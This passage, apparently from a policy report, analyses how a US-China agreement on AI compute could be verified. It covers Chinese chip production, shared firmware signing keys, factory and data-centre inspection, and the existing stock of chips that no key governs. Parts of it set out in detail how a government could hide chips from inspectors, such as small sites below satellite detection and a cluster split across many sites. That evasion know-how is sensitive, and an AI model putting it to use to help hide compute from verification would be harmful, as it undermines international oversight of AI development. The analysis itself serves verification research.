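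Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese-made AI computing power, which would put the national total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If all 3.5 million chips were as powerful as the average Ascend, the total would be about 2 million H100-equivalents.

### What holds production back

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

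Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, or dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies (the yield) is

e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. In Epoch AI's illustration, a phone chip of 137 mm² has a yield of 70%, and the same defect density would give an 800 mm² die a yield of only 12%. It would give 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size Huawei used in its 2025 flagship, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller dies for this reason.

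SMIC's wafer capacity is no longer the tightest limit, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce replacements. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 use Chinese-made HBM.

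Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into a finished chip, is one of China's strengths, but it is becoming harder. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations, and most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A single packaging failure can then waste several good dies and their memory. JP Morgan assumes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a module, so a new factory adds little to supply in the year it opens.

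### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely entirely on Chinese-made HBM. The estimate leaves out smuggled memory and chips that use slower memory, so actual output could be higher. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only 11 million. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, however, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million in 2030.

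Earlier forecasts have held up fairly well. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 (The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*), very close to Epoch AI's later estimate, although the two may not be independent. SemiAnalysis also correctly expected SMIC to stop being the main bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used deliberately generous assumptions to project 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, which now looks about a third too high, and 4 million in 2027.

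Huawei's designs are ahead of schedule. It plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The training version is due three quarters early, but Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The same shortage threatens a draft government plan for a $295 billion network of data centres by 2028, with 80% of its chips made in China (James, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, 2026).

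### Calculating the reach

Suppose every American chip made for export in 2026 had contained the shared key. Calculating its reach requires estimates of how much computing power China gets from each foreign source and how much it produces itself.

Licensed imports were small because Beijing kept most H200s out of the mainland. A reasonable guess is 50,000 H100-equivalents, counting each H200 as one H100 because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. This leaves out the weaker workstation cards that Chinese companies also buy legally.

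Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025, with a 90% range of 190,000 to 1.3 million. It combines alleged diversions from court cases and press investigations with estimates of sales on China's unofficial market, then adjusts for undetected cases.

*中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026, in Korean) reports a newer estimate, which the Institute for Progress published in October 2026. The estimate put the computing power available to Chinese AI companies at 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with 22% from smuggled chips and 24% rented abroad. That implies about 1 million smuggled H100-equivalents in all. Subtracting the 660,000 that Epoch AI counts through 2025 leaves about 350,000 for 2026. The calculation below uses 400,000.

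Rented computing is the hardest to estimate. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and considers the low end more likely. The Institute for Progress's share works out to 1.1 million. If Chinese companies added a little under half of that 1.1 million in 2026, the figure for the year is 500,000.

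A shared key would reach K / (K + D) of China's new computing power, where K is the amount on chips with the key and D is the amount on chips without it. If K is 0.95 million H100-equivalents and Chinese-made chips put D at 1.1 million, the share is 0.95 / 2.05, or 46%.

| Case | Key only on chips licensed for China | Key on every exported American chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 estimates | 2% | 46% |
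| Chinese output doubles | 2% | 30% |
| Rentals end | 3% | 29% |
| Rentals end and Chinese output doubles | 2% | 17% |
| Rentals and smuggling end, and Chinese output doubles | 2% | 2% |
| Beijing admits 600,000 more H200s | 25% | 58% |

Washington would find it easiest to accept a key only on chips licensed for China, but that key would reach almost none of China's new computing power. This is because smugglers mostly divert chips that Nvidia sold to other countries, and Chinese companies also rent chips in those countries. A verification-only key would also reach less than the table shows, because the owner of a smuggled chip is unlikely to show the chip's reports to an inspector. Without the smuggled chips, the key would reach 27% of China's new computing power in 2026 instead of 46%.

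Chinese output may already be close to the doubled case. With the higher estimate of 2 million H100-equivalents, a shared key would reach about 32% of China's new computing power in 2026. The table's figures can be roughly checked against official statistics. China reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier (ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026)). If the government counts 16-bit operations, the increase is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.55 million the table assumes inside China for 2026, though the official count may leave out smuggled chips.

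Export controls and limits on overseas rentals leave China with less computing power, but a larger share of it is on chips that no American key could govern. Before Washington restricted rentals in November, the Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with about 65% on American-designed chips (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)). A shared key on those chips would have reached more of China's computing power. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had begun requiring partners abroad to serve mostly non-Chinese customers even before the November rule.

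Selling China more chips with the key would raise the share of its new computing power that the key governs, but it might not reduce the amount outside the agreement. The Institute for Progress has argued that imports would add to Chinese production rather than replace it, because Huawei cannot meet demand and Beijing will keep requiring some buyers to use Chinese chips. If so, the last row of the table includes as many ungoverned Chinese chips as the first.

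### A key that binds mainly the United States

If the key also covered American chips used in the United States, it would govern nearly all new computing power there but less than half of China's. Beijing could ask to see records of American training runs, while a Chinese laboratory could train on Ascend chips without reporting anything.

If the shared key could stop chips from running, China's many uncovered chips would give Beijing one-sided leverage. If the two governments failed to agree on a renewal, the chips made for the United States in 2026 would stop working, while China would still have 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own from that year.

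The imbalance will probably grow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that if Washington strictly enforced limits on rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American computing power would be 12 times China's in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would rise to 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or fall to 5 if it grew quickly. In either case, almost all of China's new computing power would come from Chinese chips, so a key on American chips would reach very little of it.

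### Whether weaker Chinese chips keep the key useful

The best argument for a key on American chips alone is that not all computing power is equally useful, and Chinese companies may need Nvidia's chips for the work an agreement would restrict. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes a common compromise in which companies train models on rented chips abroad and run them on chips in China.

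The effects of the November rule support this argument. According to the Korean report, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is also having trouble with a model it had planned to release that month. A third developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign computing. China's largest data centres are also far behind America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

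If poor software made Chinese chips only half as useful for training, the key would reach 63% of China's new computing power for training in 2026, instead of 46%. That is a meaningful share, and the memory shortage could keep it from falling quickly before 2028.

But an agreement that caps training runs has to stop every large run, not just most of them. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, a tenth of China's estimated 2026 output, or 110,000 H100-equivalents, would complete a run at the cap of 10^26 operations in 26 days. With software half as efficient, the run would take 53 days. The memory shortage would not prevent this, since the 240,000 Ascends with Chinese-made HBM amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

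A much higher cap would be harder to break. A run of 10^28 operations would occupy all of China's 2026 chip output for almost nine months, even with software as good as Nvidia's. Weak chips therefore protect an agreement only if its cap is far above what Chinese companies could reach on their own chips. A shortage of computing power has not kept Chinese developers very far behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months.

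Better software from Huawei would also shrink Nvidia's advantage. Epoch AI expects Chinese laboratories to find faults in Huawei's software as they use it more, much as American laboratories helped Nvidia improve its own. Chinese laboratories have more reason to use Huawei's software as Washington makes it harder for them to use Nvidia's chips.

### Putting the same keys in Chinese chips

The most direct remedy is for Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and China's other chip designers to build the same two-signature check into their chips. Huawei's Ascend chips already verify their firmware at start-up, so the basic technique would not be new to the company. Each company would have to give up sole control of its root key.

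China would have to reveal the firmware's source code, and probably the chip's design, so that American engineers could look for a way around the check. The engineers would also want to cut open sample chips, which could embarrass China and give Washington evidence for sanctions. A teardown of Huawei's 2025 flagship found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, and Epoch AI says Huawei obtained large amounts of both by evading export controls. Chinese officials would probably demand an amnesty before handing over any chips.

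In a paired regime, Beijing would have to sign Nvidia's firmware and Washington would have to sign Huawei's, but the two companies could keep separate designs. If the governments deadlocked, both countries would lose most of their new computing power, so the arrangement would be much more balanced than a key on American chips alone. The amounts at stake would still be very unequal, with Nvidia making 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and all Chinese companies together perhaps 1.1 million.

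Beijing would have to show American engineers the firmware they were approving and also disclose how many chips China made. Otherwise Huawei could run a separate production line for chips that did not need an American signature.

### Inspecting factories

Both arrangements therefore need some check on production. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production, but only three would inspect factories. They consider tracking feasible because so few companies make the essential parts, and they propose halting any factory that inspectors could not track. Most of the companies they name are outside China, but the Chinese supply chain is concentrated too. They also think a factory making leading AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether a government would let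 inspectors in.

Inspectors who only counted wafers could miss many chips. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Hiding 200,000 of these chips, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, would take 8,000 wafers, about 1% of the advanced wafers SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process in 2026. A factory could also understate its yield and divert the extra dies.

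High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be much easier to count while it remains scarce. Each 950 with HBM needs at least four stacks, so 200,000 chips would need at least 800,000 stacks. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Chinese factories will supply Huawei with only about 960,000 in 2026. This check will become less effective as CXMT expands, and it would not detect the version of the 950 that uses ordinary memory.

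To make any of these counts convincing, China would have to reveal SMIC's output, yields and customers, and which foreign machines SMIC uses. American officials could use that information to tighten export controls. The inspections would involve the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Limiting total computing power

The two governments could limit each country's AI computing power without putting a shared key in the chips. They could set the limit in H100-equivalents or, more simply, in megawatts of electricity for AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

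China would have to declare the location, power supply and purpose of its large data centres, but it could keep its firmware and chip designs secret. Inspectors would still need access, because AI chips are hard to distinguish from ordinary servers by satellite. They would also need a more accurate starting count. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's computing power only to within a factor of ten.

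Choosing the limits would be hard even with perfect information. Equal limits would require Washington to give up its lead, while limits based on current capacity would require Beijing to accept being behind. Equal limits on electricity would still favour the United States, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. One Huawei system of 384 chips draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware).

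A limit on total computing power would restrict useful work as well as dangerous training, and it would not show how either country used the computing power it kept. But it would apply to both Ascend and Nvidia chips, and neither government would need to sign the other's firmware.

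## Existing chips that no key governs

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed tomorrow to put shared keys in every new chip, or to limit each country's total computing power, the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use would have no such key. A government that hid enough of these chips could train a forbidden model without making or buying new ones.

### How large the existing stock is

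Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That figure almost certainly measures computing power rather than the number of chips, because Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The two measures can differ greatly, since Epoch AI counts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 46,554 H100-equivalents and a single B300 as about 2.3.

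Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It had traced only 15% of the total to specific facilities.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. About 40 million of these would be running, assuming chips take three months to install.

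Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that by 3 December 2026 the group had located 46% of the computing power in use, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That share is three times the earlier one, but the total is also much larger, so the central estimate for computing power at unidentified sites is about 22 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 17 million in the older figures. Most of it is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites and on the United States.

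About 400,000 of China's 1.12 million came from Nvidia's official sales, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures, and most of the rest must be Huawei's Ascend chips. The 1.12 million leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's total at the end of 2025 to about 1.8 million. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million that December, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

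Three rough methods give similar totals for China at the end of 2026. Adding the year's estimated production, smuggling and licensed imports to the 1.8 million gives 3.3 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate comes to 3.5 million, excluding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be about 4 million out of 40 million. The three methods share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

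### What hidden chips could train

Suppose a government hides N H100-equivalents and uses them for a training run of C operations. At the rate assumed earlier, 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second for each chip, the run takes

C / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

The table gives the result for three sizes of training run. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a limit of 10^24 operations, the earlier examples use a cap of 10^26, and the largest training run on public record used about 5 × 10^26.

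| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1.12 million | 37 minutes | 2.6 days | 13 days |

The bottom row unrealistically assumes that China hides every chip Epoch AI attributed to it at the end of 2025. But China could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in a month with only 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, about 3% of its likely stock at the end of 2026.

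The draft treaty would leave no more than 16 H100s unmonitored because its limit is much lower. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations. However, Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals shows that the treaty would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, which the same 16 chips could exceed in six months.

As of July 2026, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish these figures, and some 2026 runs were very probably larger. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 operations. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need four years for a run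 of that size, so it could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations long before it could match the largest runs.

The times in the table could be too long. Epoch AI rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% use would halve every time in the table. Better algorithms would shorten the times further by reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given ability.

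The table also leaves out factors that would make a secret project harder. Chips need very fast connections to work together on one model, and a government that had collected them from many buyers would have to build that network in secret. Developing a model also takes much more computing than the final training run alone. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

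Power is a particular problem for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's flagship data centre uses 170 megawatts to support 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need about 210 megawatts. Judging from Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, the largest American site, could support the same computing with about 85 megawatts.

The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to run models. OpenAI divided its computing about equally in 2025 between research and serving its users, so a government that diverted all its companies' chips to one training run would have to shut down services that people use every day, and outsiders would notice. But even with a cap on training, a cluster too small to train a frontier model could still run many copies of one that somebody had already trained or stolen.

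### How inspectors might find them

Sales records are the best place to start, because they cover most of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave only about a million H100-equivalents with no known owner, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is reasonable for a private group but too low for a government, which could order a known company to move its chips to a secret site while the records still showed the right owner. The records show even less about Ascend chips, since Epoch AI assigns all of them to Chinese customers as a group.

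Customs records can reveal smuggling, but investigators would still have to find the buildings where the chips went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A large data centre is hard to disguise from above because it needs so much cooling. A 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but would need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out.

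Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of rooftop chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with a common type of air conditioner. In tests, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

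The 10-megawatt limit applies to power, so the amount of computing that could be missed below it depends on the chips. Ten megawatts would support about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. Some data centres above the limit could also be missed. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

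Electricity records could also fail to reveal a hidden site. AI data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a hidden site of 100 H100-equivalents from millions of ordinary businesses. They would need the utility's records, which a host government could withhold or alter, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

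Informants can reveal chips that cameras miss, since someone has to install, maintain and use them. Informants are most useful for large projects with many employees. A small site needs few people, and a government can choose them carefully and punish anyone who talks. Comparing informants' reports with sales records would help. According to one allegation, Megaspeed, the Singapore company under American investigation, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

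Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. If somebody does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A site of 10,000 would take nearly ten months to exceed a cap of 10^26 operations, while a site of 100,000 would take a month. A government could also divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among a hundred small sites. The connections between the sites would slow training, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that newer training methods need less communication.

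### Declaring, refitting and gathering chips

An agreement would probably begin with a census, in which each government declared its chips and their locations. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of relevant chips, data centres and chip factories. The American part would be fairly easy to start, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese part would be much harder, because it would include smuggled chips, whose owners have reason not to declare them.

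Even a good census could miss enough chips for a breakout. If China had 3.5 million H100-equivalents and declared 95% of them, the undeclared 175,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 17 days. Inspectors could count chips and record serial numbers by hand without cryptographic keys. To verify the chips' identities cryptographically, they would have to rely on keys and certificates that Nvidia or Huawei controls.

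New firmware would again raise the whole question of who holds the keys, because a retrofit in China would need signatures from both Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's chips, including smuggled ones, supplied about 60% of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. The additions estimated for 2026 would lower that share to about 45%, and most of the rest depends on Huawei's keys.

The governments could not add a root key of their own to finished chips, but they could share an existing one. With RSA, its signature method, Nvidia could split its secret exponent d into two numbers, d₁ and d₂, that add up to d. Each government would raise the hash h to the power of its own number, and someone would multiply the results:

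h^(d₁) × h^(d₂) = h^d mod n.

This is an ordinary Nvidia signature, so old chips would accept it without hardware changes. But Nvidia held all of d before the split, and nobody could prove it had destroyed every copy. Beijing would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor an American agency had kept one, and Washington would have the same doubt about Huawei's key.

A retrofit would also reach only the chips that their owners submit for it. Current firmware does not expire, so a chip at a hidden site could keep running the old version for as long as the hardware worked. Rollback protection would not help, because it takes effect only after the owner installs a newer version.

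Monitors outside the chip do not depend on either maker's keys. The power sensors and network devices described earlier can in principle monitor old chips as well as new ones, including those with weak built-in security. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such methods can cover every case. The monitors can also only be installed at known sites, so a census would have to come first.

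Gathering chips into a few inspected sites would make all this easier. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme depends on this, although only one of the eight proposals they compare, the draft treaty on superintelligence, calls for it. Inspectors could work at the site, and if they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator could switch those chips off while inspectors checked that they stayed off. In the worst case, someone could cut the power to the whole building. This would give the agreement a way to stop chips without a signing key, but the host government would still control whether they were shut off.

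Moving the chips would be a very large job. China's 3.5 million H100-equivalents would fill about 43 sites the size of Horinger. Each country would also put its AI industry in places its rival knew about and could attack. A government that feared a first strike might prefer to keep its chips scattered, even if it had no plan to cheat.

### How long old chips would matter

The cheapest option is to put keys in new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out, but AI chips last a fairly long time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that they generally work for several years and that many sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use, though experts disagree about exactly how long they last.

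Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how often AI chips fail. When it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so permanent failures may be rarer. But older chips may fail more often. If 9% failed permanently each year, about half would still work after seven years.

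Old chips have also kept much of their value. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out AI chips, would retire no chips in 2026 because demand for older models was still strong. Its estimate of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue assumed rents of $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a newer Blackwell chip, and was within 4% of the true figure. At those rents, an H100 earned two-thirds as much as a Blackwell chip about 2.5 times as fast. H200 prices have also risen on China's unofficial market.

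Old chips will lose importance mainly because new ones outnumber them. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped processors equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025.

The next table shows what share of total computing power would still come from chips installed by the end of 2026 if none of them failed. The first two percentage columns assume that the total keeps growing at its recent rate, about 2.5-fold a year for the world and 1.9-fold for China. The last column assumes that the world keeps adding 30 million H100-equivalents a year, about as many as in 2026.

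| Years after 2026 | World, at recent growth | China, at recent growth | World, with yearly additions held at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 53% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 4% | 25% |

If every new chip had a key, chips without keys would make up a small part of the world's computing power within three years at recent growth rates. In China, Huawei's new chips would need keys as well as Nvidia's. If an agreement also limited chip production, the old chips' share would shrink more slowly, because fewer new chips would be added.

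Waiting does much less to protect a fixed cap on training. If 9% of a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents failed each year, about 62,000 would still work after five years. They could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 46 days, compared with 29 for the full stock. By then, better algorithms would probably have more than offset the loss of chips.
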